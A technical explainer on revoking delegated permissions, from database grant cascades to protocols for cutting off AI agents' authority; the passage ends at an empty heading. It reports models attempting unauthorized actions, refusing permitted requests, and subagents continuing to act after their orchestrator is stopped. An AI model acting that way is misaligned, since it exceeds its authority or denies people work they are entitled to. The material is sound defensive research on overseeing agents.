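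| Shortcut | Grants to revoke, if they exist | Who then tries to use the right |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ to v₂ | v₁ to v₂ | v₂ |
| v₀ to v₃ | v₁ to v₃, v₂ to v₃ | v₃ |
| v₁ to v₃ | v₀ to v₃, v₂ to v₃ | v₃ |

This gives 2³ = 8 graphs that a system cannot distinguish if it stores only access or reachability. With ten agents, there would be 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

### How much memory this takes

The table compares three sets of rules, where r is the number of independent rights. The counts for three agents leave out the extra state that a history enters after an invalid action.

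| Rules | Residual states for three agents and one right | Memory in general | Memory for 1,000 agents and one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 8 | order rN bits | 1,000 bits |
| Unrestricted delegation with cascading revocation | 332 | order rN² bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| One grantor per agent, with cascading revocation | 29 | order rN log N bits | about 10,000 bits |

Without revocation, nobody loses access, so the system only needs to remember whether each agent has each right. With revocation, it must also remember who granted the right to whom. Each of the N agents could have received a right from the owner or from any of the other N − 1 agents, so there are N² possible grants. Almost every combination of these grants is a different residual state.

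Deleting unsupported grants saves very little memory. The persistent-edge rule keeps them as dormant grants, which gives three agents 512 possible states. Deleting them reduces that to 332, but storing the state still takes nine bits.

A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, so a database can easily keep a complete record. The size matters more for a language model that has to carry the record in a short summary. The figure is also a worst case, and a system with few grants could list them.

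If every agent has exactly one grantor, the system only has to store one name per agent, which takes about log N bits. But then no agent can have a backup source of authority. Suppose the owner grants a right to X and Y, and X also grants it to Y. Under unrestricted delegation, Y keeps the right if only one of them revokes. If the system allows Y only one grantor, Y loses the right when that grantor revokes, even if the other has not.

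In the running graph, B's revocation would remove access from D, E, F and G, as in RDM2000. Saving 990,000 bits hardly seems worth this much over-revocation when storage is cheap. Limiting each agent to a small number Δ of grantors would be a reasonable compromise, since it keeps some backup sources and takes on the order of rNΔ log(eN/Δ) bits.

### Grants that a system could safely forget

Under the reachability rule, with repeated grants merged, a system cannot safely discard any supported grant, because the outcome of some later sequence of revocations could depend on it. The timestamp rule is more complicated because the order of grants matters and a repeated grant may be useful.

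In Fagin's example, X kept the privilege after A revoked B's, because B had granted it to X again and B's second source, C, had authority from the owner.

Suppose instead that C's only source was a grant from B at time 35. If A revokes, B's grant to C has no earlier support left, so C loses the privilege. C's grant to B and the repeated grant to X then disappear too. No other revocation would make the repeated grant useful either, so the system could have deleted it. But to check this, the system would have had to trace where C's authority came from.

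Finding unnecessary grants could take a lot of searching when many chains overlap. An unnecessary grant takes up space but does not make a revocation wrong, so a system can delete the repeated grants that are easy to recognize and keep the rest.

Removing grants that merely look redundant today is much riskier. In *On the Notion of Redundancy in Access Control Policies*, Guarnieri, Arrigoni Neri and colleagues (2013) studied how to shrink a set of access rules without changing current permissions. They point out that removing one redundant rule can make another necessary, and show that several versions of the problem are NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP).

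Their model has no chains of grants, so current permissions are a sensible test there. But in the running graph, B's and C's grants to D would be interchangeable under this test, so an administrator could delete either one. If the administrator deleted C's, no one's access would change until B revoked its own grant, and then D, E, F and G would all lose access.

### The effect of an incomplete record

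Choi and colleagues also calculated how often a system with an incomplete record must be wrong. Suppose there are m independent yes-or-no facts about past grants, each equally likely to be true or false, and a summary preserves at most b bits of information about them. Someone then makes a request that depends on one of these facts, chosen at random. The average error rate is at least

h⁻¹(1 − b/m)

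where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the inverse takes values between 0 and ½. (If b is larger than m, the limit is zero.) A summary that preserves half of the information leads to errors at least 11% of the time. One that preserves none is no better than guessing.

Thinking for longer does not lower this limit, because it cannot recover facts that the summary omitted. The system has to get them from the original record or another source. The formula does not give the number of words a summary needs, because a word limit does not measure how much relevant information the summary contains.

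### Tests with language models

In September 2026, Choi and colleagues turned the opening example into a test for language models. The test uses pairs of invented histories from a shared workspace. Both histories in a pair have the same current permissions, later revocation and final request, but the system should allow the request in one and deny it in the other.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly. A model that always allowed requests would be right half the time but would get no credit. Random guessing would get credit for a quarter of the pairs.

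The main comparison tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 16 pairs each. Each model saw a 256-token extract of the events (a token is a word or part of a word). In some runs it could also look up the correct decision in a trusted record, and in others the lookup returned a placebo with no information from the record.

| Model | Extract alone | With placebo lookup | With trusted decision |
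|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0/16 | 0/16 | 16/16 |
| Gemma 4 | 0/16 | 0/16 | 16/16 |
| Ministral 3 | 0/16 | 0/16 | 16/16 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2/16 | 0/16 | 15/16 |

These differences are too large to be chance, even with so few pairs. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 81% to 100% when a model scores 16 out of 16, and from 0% to about 19% when it scores 0 out of 16. But the trusted lookup gave the models the answer, so the last column only measures whether they used it.

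In another test, Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode on looked up the decision in only 24 of 64 histories. It answered all 24 correctly but got only 12 of 32 pairs right, compared with all 32 with reasoning off.

The low scores with extracts do not show that the models reasoned badly. In a separate test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two histories in each pair were identical, so no consistent method could have answered both correctly. GPT-5.6 got 0 of 32 pairs right from these extracts and 30 of 32 from the full histories, where its only two errors were refusals of permitted requests.

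However, a full history is not always enough. When the four open-weight models had to decide immediately from a complete transcript, none got more than 3 of 128 pairs right, although some of Gemma 4's failures were formatting errors. On a different set of 32 pairs, the models received a more structured history and could analyze it before deciding. Three of them got at least 30 pairs right, and Mistral Small 4 got 10. The two tests differed in several ways, so the extra analysis may not explain all of the improvement.

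### Keeping the record up to date

An agent that works for a long time may have to update its own notes as permissions change. To test this, Choi and colleagues gave two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, histories of 64 events in batches of eight. After each batch, the model rewrote its notes in at most 1,024 tokens. It received the final revocation and request only after the last update.

In the tests, earlier grants ended by direct revocation in 32 pairs, by a cascade in another 32 and by expiry in another 32. For comparison, the models also answered from the full history and from a correct record of the grants.

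| How earlier grants ended | Model | Correct record | Full history | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Qwen3.6 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Revocation | Gemma 4 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Cascade | Qwen3.6 | 30 | 30 | 19 |
| Cascade | Gemma 4 | 31 | 28 | 18 |
| Expiry | Qwen3.6 | 32 | 31 | 14 |
| Expiry | Gemma 4 | 29 | 31 | 15 |

In total, Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right using its own notes and 94 using a correct record, while Gemma 4 got 61 and 88. The space limit does not explain the gap, because the longest correct record took only 833 tokens.

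The two models tended to fail in different ways. Choi and colleagues ran each set of notes through a program that applied the revocation rules exactly. The program often got a wrong answer from Qwen3.6's notes or could not process them. When the program got the right answer from those notes, Qwen3.6 nearly always did too.

Gemma 4's expiry notes passed in 30 of 32 pairs, but the model itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. In every cascade pair, its notes failed because they broke the rules for a valid record, for example by keeping a grant but omitting the earlier grant it depended on. When the program ignored the faulty entries, the rest gave the right answers in 31 of the 32 pairs. Gemma 4 had therefore kept most of the information it needed, but not in a form an access-control system could safely use.

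These results come from two models, a few fixed patterns of grants and one run of each test. They are a good reason not to rely on an agent's notes for access control, but they don't show how often an agent would fail in an ordinary workplace.

### Checking permissions outside the model

It is safer to keep the record in a separate system that checks each action before carrying it out. Choi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6 on 128 histories, using the short extracts. Without an enforced check, the model attempted eight unauthorized actions, and all took effect. In a separate run with the check, it again attempted eight, but none took effect.

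The check did not improve the model's decisions. The model got no pairs right in either run, and blocking forbidden actions does not help when the model wrongly refuses a permitted one. The check moves the grant record from the model's notes to a system that can apply the rules reliably, but it does not reduce how much information must be stored.

That system must also identify which agent is making each request. If several short-lived agents share one service account and the system checks only the account name, it cannot determine whose authority to check, even with a perfect record of their grants.

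## Which AI agents lose authority when one delegation is withdrawn

A system has to identify both the agent making a request and whoever authorized it, and with AI agents the authorizer can change several times during one task. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes an engineer who asks an orchestrator (an agent that coordinates others) to find out why an online checkout has become slow. The orchestrator finds a specialist agent, checks who published it and gives it part of the work. The specialist may then need permission to restart a payment service.

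This is a simple chain, but agents often share helpers. Liu and colleagues, whose VERA scheme deals with this problem, mention a task agent that gets authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. A shared agent may also belong to another company, and then no single catalog lists all the delegations.

The graph from the running example can represent such a system. A is now a company's main account, B and C are orchestrators, D is a specialist that both of them use, and E, F and G are agents further down the graph. They all have permission to read table T.

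### What current systems revoke

Many agent systems rely on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues the application an *access token*, which it presents with each request, and often a *refresh token* for obtaining new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) lets an application ask the server to cancel one of its own tokens. If the application cancels a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens based on the same approval, if it can revoke access tokens. The server refuses requests to cancel another application's token, so B could not use this method to cancel a token issued to D.

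An agent can also trade its token for a new one to use with another service. The new token can name both the user and the agent acting for them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes the trade as a one-time event that does not tightly link the two tokens, and leaves it to each implementation whether revoking one token also revokes the other. The new token may therefore keep working after the server revokes the original.

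The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, also uses OAuth, although authorization is optional. In its July revision, MCP's *Authorization* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbids it to pass on any others. This prevents an attacker from using one stolen token to access several services. But the document has no rule for withdrawing authority that one agent has passed to another.

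When an agent needs more permissions, MCP clients should request a token that covers the new permissions and the ones they requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says this supports long-running work. This approach also makes revocation clumsy, because canceling the token ends every permission the agent has collected.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, reached version 1.0.1 in May 2026. The protocol lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request can travel up the chain until it reaches a person. According to AGNTCY, the current working draft explicitly does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol has to supply those rules.

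Revoking an agent's certificate has a much broader effect, because the certificate links the agent's identity to a cryptographic key, and without it the agent can no longer prove who it is to anyone. Revocation is the right response to a stolen key, but it is excessive if B no longer needs D's help. Some designs keep the real credential in a vault and give the agent only a reference to it. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that revocation then only requires invalidating the reference. This cuts off one agent, but the system still needs a rule for the agents to which that agent delegated authority.

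### Chains in which each record has one parent

The Agent Passport System, an individual's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has included cascading revocation since Pidlisnyi's first draft in March 2026. The September version, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), specifies that each delegation is a signed record that identifies one parent record. A child record cannot allow more than its parent, for example in spending or duration. Anyone who checks a chain of these records must reject it if any record in it has been revoked, even if nobody has listed the affected agents.

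Liu and colleagues, who cite a draft from early 2026, treat this design as a tree in which revoking a delegation removes the recipient and every agent below it. Revocation under the September draft can remove fewer agents, because one agent can hold records from two independent chains and an optional rule requires each chain to be judged separately. In the running graph, D would have one record from B and another from C, so D would keep its authority through C if B revoked its delegation.

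E may lose its authority because its record names only one of D's two records as its parent. If D used B's record to authorize E, E and G lose their authority when B revokes. Whether F also loses its authority depends on which record D used to authorize F. This resembles Redell's capabilities, where each copy has exactly one source. D can use C's record to authorize E again, but nobody can attach E's old record to a new parent.

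Pidlisnyi also forbids agents to combine chains. If B and C each gave D a budget of $100, D could not use both for a $150 purchase.

Other proposals focus on carrying a delegation chain securely between systems. *AIP* (2026) describes a token that works with both MCP and A2A and grows by 340 to 380 bytes with each delegation. The implementation rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the chain inside an ordinary OAuth token. No standard format existed in April 2026, when *AI Identity* reported that a US government project and industry guidance had both called the lack of one a blocking gap for companies that want to use agents.

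A standard format for delegation chains would help, but it would not be enough to determine which agents lose authority after a revocation. A chain shows one source of an agent's authority, and the agent may keep that authority if it has another source.

### Revoking one arrow

In VERA, a revocation names one delegation, which is an edge in the graph. Liu and colleagues assume that an agent has authority if at least one valid path leads to it from a *root*, a starting point that everyone involved has agreed to trust. Let Γ be the delegation graph for one permission, and let reach(Γ) be the set of agents that some path from a root reaches. If someone revokes edge e, the agents that should lose authority are

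lost(e, Γ) = reach(Γ) \ reach(Γ \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". In words, these are the agents that had a path before the revocation and have none after it.

An agent loses authority if every path to it from a root uses the revoked edge e. This is SQL's reachability rule applied to agents instead of grants. In the running graph, G has two paths, A → B → D → E → G and A → C → D → E → G. Both use the edge from D to E, so G loses its authority if D revokes that edge. If B revokes its edge to D, G keeps its authority because the path through C remains.

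A computer can apply the rule quickly by searching the graph once with the edge and once without it. Liu and colleagues make this result the standard that agent software must meet, and they provide signed evidence that lets other organizations check it. They do not claim to have invented a new algorithm.

### Two ways to remove the wrong agents

The rule reveals errors in two simpler methods. A *tree cascade* removes the recipient of the revoked delegation and every agent below it. A *single-organization cascade* does the same, but only among the agents the revoking organization can see.

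To see both errors in the running graph, suppose that G belongs to a different company from the other agents.

| Method | Who loses authority if B revokes its delegation to D | Who loses authority if D revokes its delegation to E |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | nobody | E, G |
| Tree cascade | D, E, F, G | E, G |
| Single-organization cascade | D, E, F | E |

When B revokes its delegation, the tree cascade removes authority from four agents that still have a path through C. C's work may then fail because it relies on D, although neither C nor anyone above it has changed anything. This over-revocation can disrupt a business.

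When D revokes, the single-organization cascade misses G, so G can still read the table even though its only path of authority is gone. This under-revocation is a security failure, and D's company may not know about G. The same method also over-revokes in the other column, so limiting a cascade to one organization does not make it a cautious version of the tree cascade.

Companies have practical reasons for revoking this way. An OAuth server can cancel the tokens it issued, and administrators can usually change permissions only in their own systems. An agent's delegations can cross company boundaries much more easily than an administrator's authority can.

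### Revoking several delegations together

A system can calculate each revocation correctly and still get the combined result wrong. For example, B and C might revoke their delegations to D at the same moment, with two servers each processing one revocation using the graph as it was before either revocation.

- The first server removes the edge from B to D, finds that D still has a path through C, and reports that nobody loses authority.
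- The second server removes the edge from C to D, finds a path through B, and reports the same.

Combining the two reports gives an empty list. But with both edges gone, D has no path from A, so D, E, F and G should all lose their authority. For a set R of revoked edges, the correct calculation removes all of them before searching:

lost(R, Γ) = reach(Γ) \ reach(Γ \ R)

Processing the revocations one after the other also works if the second calculation uses the graph as updated by the first. The first revocation then removes no agents, and the second removes all four. The mistake comes from using the old graph for both calculations, which can easily happen when separate servers handle the requests in parallel.

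Liu and colleagues tested this mistake on 200 random graphs of 80 agents each, using 39,991 sets of two to four delegations to agents with several grantors. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. It missed 0.24 agents on average and five at most. It gave the right answer in the other sets, often because one revocation alone accounted for all the agents that lost authority.

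The rate comes from artificial graphs, so it is not an estimate for real systems. But the situation is quite likely during a security incident, when an administrator may withdraw every delegation that depends on a stolen key and missing an agent would be especially harmful.

### What the experiments measured

The main experiment used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran seven fixed workflows and 18 variations of a customer-support workflow, for a total of 25 combinations of workflow and input. They ran each 20 times and recorded who called whom, for which permission, and which organization each agent belonged to. The 500 runs produced 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several grantors, and in eight, organizations shared an agent.

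They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation and compared each method's result with the formula.

| Method | Exact results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 1,960 | 100% |
| Rechecking every credential against the complete graph | 1,960 | 100% |
| Single-organization cascade | 960 | 49.0% |
| Tree cascade | 700 | 35.7% |

VERA's perfect score is expected because the formula that defines the correct answer is also VERA's rule. The score shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule is the right policy. Rechecking every credential gives the same answers, but the checker must have the complete graph.

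In 320 of the withdrawals, the agent that lost a delegation still had another grantor. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all of these cases, while the tree cascade and a method that revokes the whole agent never did. The single-organization cascade failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organization should have lost authority.

The 20 repeats of each combination were deterministic, so the 1,960 withdrawals include only 98 distinct ones. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the 25 combinations as the units of analysis. On that basis, the tree cascade over-revoked for 46.9% of delegations on average, with a 95% interval from 29.3% to 64.8%. The single-organization cascade under-revoked for 61.6% on average, with a 95% interval from 45.6% to 76.7%.

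Even these figures describe only the workflows chosen for the experiment, and a different selection could have included more shared agents or none. The error rate of the single-organization cascade also depends on how agents were assigned to organizations. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary agent software can produce both failures, but it does not measure how often they happen in deployment.

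A smaller test tried the same record format on the agent frameworks A2A, AutoGen and CrewAI, using nine recorded workflows with 53 delegations. All the signatures were valid, and the single-organization cascade missed agents in all 19 cases that crossed an organizational boundary. Some of the records came from artifacts built for the test, so the results show little more than that the format is compatible with these frameworks.

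To get closer to real use, Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 public LangGraph applications, excluding tests and tutorials. In 31 of them, at least one step had several steps leading to it. They could apply their method only to the 18 graphs without cycles. Eight of those 18 had a step with several steps leading to it, and the tree cascade gave a wrong result for 54.9% of the edges.

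They call this lower-bound evidence because reading the code can miss connections that a program makes only while running. But the evidence could also overstate the problem, because an arrow in these graphs means that one step of a program can follow another, and the second step may need no authority from the first. The sample shows that branching and merging workflows are common in public code, but it is still unknown how many of them involve delegated permissions.

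### When one grantor is not enough

The formula assumes that one valid path is enough. This suits a specialist that B and C each delegated to independently, but not a payment that needs two approvals. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines several types of agent delegation, including one that is valid only if a certain number of a group's members approve it.

Suppose D may read the table only if both B and C authorize it. If B revokes its authorization, D should lose its authority at once, and so should E, F and G, which depend on D. The tree cascade, which revokes too much when either authorization is enough, gives the correct result here. VERA's formula would wrongly leave all four agents with access.

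More generally, an agent might need any k of n named grantors. A system can then start from the roots and repeatedly add any agent that has valid delegations from at least k of its grantors that already have authority. It stops when it can add no more. If D needed two of three grantors, the first withdrawal would remove no agents, and the second would remove D and every agent below it. With k = 1, this procedure gives the same result as VERA's formula.

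The system must store the list of required grantors separately from the current delegations. Otherwise, a rule that D needs "all of its grantors" would still be met after B revoked, because C, the only grantor left, would count as all of them. Liu and colleagues state that VERA does not cover such policies. An administrator would have to check which permissions need more than one approval before adopting VERA.

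### Letting an outside party check the result

If G's company hears that G has lost its authority, it may want proof. It cannot simply search the graph, because D's company may not want to reveal all of its delegations. VERA therefore relies on digital signatures, which anyone with an organization's public key can verify. It works as follows:

1. When one agent delegates to another, the grantor's organization signs the delegation.
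2. The recipient's organization adds it to a list of all the delegations that the recipient has accepted, and signs the list.
3. To revoke a delegation, the grantor's organization signs a notice that names it and adds the notice to a log.
4. Whoever announces the result divides a signed roster of all the agents that had authority into those that keep it and those that lose it.

The proof contains one valid path from a root for each agent that keeps its authority, and the signed list from step 2 for each agent that loses it. Every delegation on that list must either have been revoked or come from another agent that loses its authority.

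Suppose D revokes its delegation to E. The announcement places A, B, C, D and F in the first group, with a path for each, and E and G in the second. E's list contains only the revoked delegation from D, and G's contains only the one from E. A valid path to either agent would have to start at A, which is outside the second group, and enter the group through a delegation that still works. The lists contain no such delegation, so no valid path leads to E or G. Liu and colleagues assume a graph without cycles, but this argument would also work with cycles.

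The signed lists prevent a dishonest announcer from hiding a delegation. When B revokes its delegation to D, the announcer could leave out C's delegation to make it look as if D had no authority left. But D's organization has signed a list that includes C's delegation, so the checker would detect the omission. In the main experiment, the software rejected all 260 attempts to hide a delegation in this way, and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to revoke. The roster similarly prevents the announcer from leaving an agent out of both groups.

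Requiring the grantor's signature also limits the damage from a stolen key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways of recording delegations between organizations. In two of them, a thief with the recipient's key could invent a new grantor, because only the recipient's organization had to approve the link. The third also required the grantor's signature and rejected the false claim.

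The checking is fast enough to be practical. For 2,000 agents, computing who loses authority took about two milliseconds, and verifying the proof took just under half a second. A system does this when it receives a revocation, not every time an agent uses a tool. The privacy benefit is limited, since the proof for 2,000 agents was 69% of the size of the full signed graph.

Even with signatures, a checker can take account only of revocations that have reached it, so withdrawn authority still looks valid until the notice arrives. Liu and colleagues also assume that organizations do not sign contradictory records. If D's company did, it could show some partners a signed list that includes C's delegation and others a signed list that omits it, and both signatures would be valid.

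The roster may be the hardest part to provide in practice. It needs a signature on behalf of the whole federation (the group of cooperating organizations), so the organizations must agree on who has authority before anyone can check who has lost it. Any roster would also go out of date quickly if agents constantly created short-lived subagents.

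## When a revocation takes effect, and work already under way

VERA's rule identifies which agents lose authority, but those agents can keep acting until a system refuses their requests. The delay depends on how often systems check authority and what work they have already accepted.

### One check per transaction

System R has such a delay because it checks a user's privileges only once per transaction. According to Griffiths and Wade, it looks up the privileges in SYSAUTH when the user first tries to use a table, then relies on a summary in memory until the transaction ends.

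In the running graph, B's revocation at time 90 takes the privilege from E. Suppose E began a transaction at time 85. If E first read T at time 88, E can keep reading it until the transaction ends. If E used only other tables before time 90, E's first attempt to read T fails. An administrator who checked SYSAUTH at time 91 would find no grant to E in either case, even though E could still be reading T in the first.

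The summary covers all the user's privileges on the table, so someone who had only read from the table could still insert rows after losing the right to do so. Suspending a user with a negative authorization would take effect with the same delay if the system checked for denials only when it made the summary.

This is reasonable when transactions last a few seconds, but much less suitable for a program that keeps one transaction open all day, because the published design sets no limit on how long an old summary can stay in use.

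### Permissions that end by themselves

If a grantor knows in advance when access should end, the system can end it without a revocation command. In *A Temporal Access Control Mechanism for Database Systems*, Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1996) attached a time interval to every authorization. For example, Bob can let John read an object from time 10 to time 50, and the system revokes the permission when the interval ends. Commercial databases at the time had no command for giving someone access for a week, so application programs had to enforce the time limit.

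The model also has rules that tie one person's access to another's. Suppose Ann can read an object from time 10 to 20 and again from 30 to 40. A WHENEVER rule gives Chris access at any time between 7 and 35 when Ann has it, so Chris can read from 10 to 20 and from 30 to 35. An ASLONGAS rule covering times 10 to 35 gives Matt access only until Ann's first interruption, so his access ends at 20 and does not resume when hers does. WHENEVER seems right for an assistant who follows Ann's work, but ASLONGAS is safer if somebody should reconsider the assistant's access after an interruption.

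Another operator, WHENEVERNOT, gives one user access exactly when another lacks it, which could be useful for a stand-in. But revoking the other user's access then gives the stand-in access, which violates Cramer and Casini's postulates.

*A decentralized temporal authorization model* combines time intervals with the grant option and System R's cascade. Users can pass on a privilege only for times when they hold it with the grant option. A revocation can therefore shorten a later grant or split it in two instead of deleting it. The table adds intervals to part of the running graph and shows what happens if B withdraws D's privilege from time 90 onwards.

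| Grant | Made at | Valid before the revocation | Valid after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to D | 40 | 40 to 200 | 40 to 89 |
| D to E | 50 | 50 to 180 | 50 to 89 |
| C to D | 60 | 100 to 150 | 100 to 150 |
| D to F | 70 | 70 to 180 | 70 to 89, and 100 to 150 |

F loses access at time 90, regains it at 100 and loses it for good after 150, with no further commands. E does not regain access, because this model keeps the timestamp rule and C's grant to D came after D's grant to E.

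An end date does not help if something goes wrong before it. If D starts stealing data at time 45, B still has to revoke D's permission. A system can reduce this problem by issuing permissions for very short periods and renewing them while the work continues.

### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

Agent systems commonly use short-lived credentials, but these can still last an hour. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that sends out 50 subagents to repair a company's software. When the assistant starts producing patches with security flaws, the operator shuts it down. But the subagents have tokens valid for an hour, so they can keep changing and deploying code until the tokens expire.

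Deochake's solution is to make each credential depend on a recent sign that the parent agent is still running:

1. The parent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the number of the current time interval. The recommended interval is ten seconds.
2. When a subagent contacts a service, it presents its credential with a recent heartbeat and signs the combination.
3. The service verifies both signatures and checks the heartbeat's age. It needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

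To revoke the subagents' authority, the operator stops the parent. No message has to reach the subagents or the services, because the last heartbeat soon becomes too old. The longest time for which a subagent can keep working is

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With the recommended settings, this is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, plus any clock error. The formula includes the interval because services measure a heartbeat's age in whole intervals.

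In one test, five workers based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, kept calling tools after their orchestrator had stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds the test lasted, and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. Both groups made about four calls a second, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls by ending the workers' access sooner, not by slowing them down. In a separate test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

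*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits this design with establishing cascading revocation in an agent hierarchy, under its assumptions about timing and keys. A service whose clock runs slow accepts old heartbeats for longer, and one whose clock runs fast may refuse valid ones. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce new heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. The 40 seconds also start only when the operator stops the parent, which may be long after the parent began to misbehave.

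A service cannot distinguish a parent that the operator has stopped from one that has crashed or lost its connection, so with the recommended settings, a network failure of about 40 seconds freezes every subagent, including those doing legitimate work. This is the right default for an agent that could do irreversible damage, but for other agents it could cause serious disruption.

The design also ties each credential to one parent, as in a tree. In the running example, D would need separate credentials from B and C to keep working after B stopped. Heartbeats make a revocation take effect quickly, but the system still needs a rule for agents with more than one parent.

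### How many actions get through

Liu and colleagues suggest a simple estimate of how much an agent can do on authority it has already lost:

actions = rate × (credential lifetime + propagation delay)

The propagation delay is the time that news of the revocation takes to arrive. For an agent that performs two actions a second, with credentials that last 300 seconds and a delay of 5 seconds, the result is

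2 × (300 + 5) = 610 actions

This estimate is for one agent in the worst case, where it renews its credential just before the issuer receives the revocation. If the credential is halfway through its life at that point, the agent performs about 310 actions. If D, E, F and G all lost their authority and worked at the same rate, they could perform a total of 2,440 actions in the worst case.

The same calculation allows a comparison with other credentials. The heartbeat row has no propagation delay because no notice has to reach the service.

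| Credential | Lifetime plus delay | Actions at two per second |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,605 seconds | 7,210 |
| Five-minute certificate | 305 seconds | 610 |
| Heartbeat, recommended settings | 40 seconds | 80 |

Many agents work faster than this. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a revocation delay of 60 seconds allows about 6,000 unauthorized calls at 100 operations per tick, where a tick is evidently one second. A delay that would rarely matter for human users, who might open a few more files in that time, may therefore be far too long for agents.

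Shortening the delay before a revocation takes effect makes services more likely to refuse legitimate requests. Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. Lowering the maximum heartbeat age from 30 seconds to 10 raised the share of legitimate requests refused from 0.15% to 1.11%.

The estimate counts actions, not harm, and one large payment can do more harm than 600 database queries. It also assumes that a service checks the agent's credential before each action, but work that a service has already accepted may go ahead without another check.

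### A task that outlives its agent

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang describe a case in which three apparently successful steps fail to stop a task. Two independent sources of authority, here called P and Q, use the same remote worker. An agent acting under P's authority has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside service. P's controller then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees the agent's process end.

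The worker can still read the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a real effect, such as a purchase, even though P has withdrawn its authority.

Each step did something useful, but none of them reached the queue:

- Canceling a task is only a request in both MCP and A2A. A confirmation does not guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped.
- Revoking a token stops new uses of that token. It may not affect a job that used the token when it started and does not need it again.
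- The end of a process shows only that one program on one machine has stopped.

Shutting down the remote worker would prevent the purchase, but it would also interrupt the work that the worker is doing for Q.

### The cut and the barriers

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol to establish that P's old authority can no longer cause anything new to happen. It starts with a *cut* at the root, P. P's authority has a version number, and the cut permanently retires the current version in a central ledger. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue or extend a permission. The ledger also records fixed lists of the services and message channels that work done under P could reach, and of the messages already in transit.

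The cut does not stop work that already has permission, so each service on the list installs a *barrier*, an entry in its own log. The service refuses any action under the retired version that arrives after the barrier. An action it accepted before the barrier stands, but the service must issue a receipt for it and show that the action cannot lead to others.

For example, suppose P revokes a privilege at noon and a payment service installs its barrier three seconds later. A payment that the service accepted one second after noon goes through and gets a receipt, but the service refuses one that arrives four seconds after noon. It tells the two apart by the order of entries in its own log, so its clock does not have to agree with the ledger's.

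### Messages in transit

Even if every service correctly reports that it has no work left under P, the reports may miss work requested in a message between services. One service might send the message before making its report, and another might make its report just before the message arrives.

The protocol therefore gives each message between services a unique identifier. Every message sent under P's retired authority must have exactly one recorded outcome. Either the recipient accepted it as work that the protocol is tracking, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. The verifier then compares the identifiers of the sent messages with those of the recorded outcomes. Comparing only the totals could miss a lost message if a duplicate made up the count.

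The verifier can reach three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The retired authority can cause no new protected action at any listed service | Rely on the revocation |
| Not quiescent | The verifier has found something still active, such as an open task or an undelivered message | Close it, or move it to another source of authority |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing or contradictory, and the verifier has found nothing definitely active | Obtain the evidence, or isolate the service |

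Neither of the last two verdicts changes to the first just because time has passed. If a service stays offline, P may never get a certificate. This is inconvenient, but a verdict that became positive after a timeout would be of little use in an emergency.

A positive verdict also does not mean that the worker is idle or the task is finished, and it does not undo a purchase that went through before the barrier.

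### Moving shared work to another source

The remote worker may continue if Q has also authorized its work. Under VERA's rule, the path from Q is enough for the worker to keep its authority. Zhu and Wang also consider which authority each piece of work is using, so Q's permission does not automatically cover a purchase the worker is carrying out under P's authority.

For each piece of work, the system records every combination of sources that would be enough to authorize it, and which combination is currently in use. If P or Q alone is enough, the work can continue after P is revoked, but only if the system explicitly moves it to Q. The system does this by making a new authorization decision under Q's current authority and recording the change in a single step. The remaining work and its permitted effects must not change. Subtasks do not move automatically with the task that created them.

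If the work needs both P and Q, it has no independent source to move to. It must finish closing down, and the verifier cannot issue a positive verdict until it does.

The explicit move prevents P's authority from continuing under Q's name. Without it, someone could relabel a purchase that only P had approved and let it go ahead. But the move adds work during a shutdown, because each shared task needs its own decision or must at least be included in a recorded group move.

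### What the tests show

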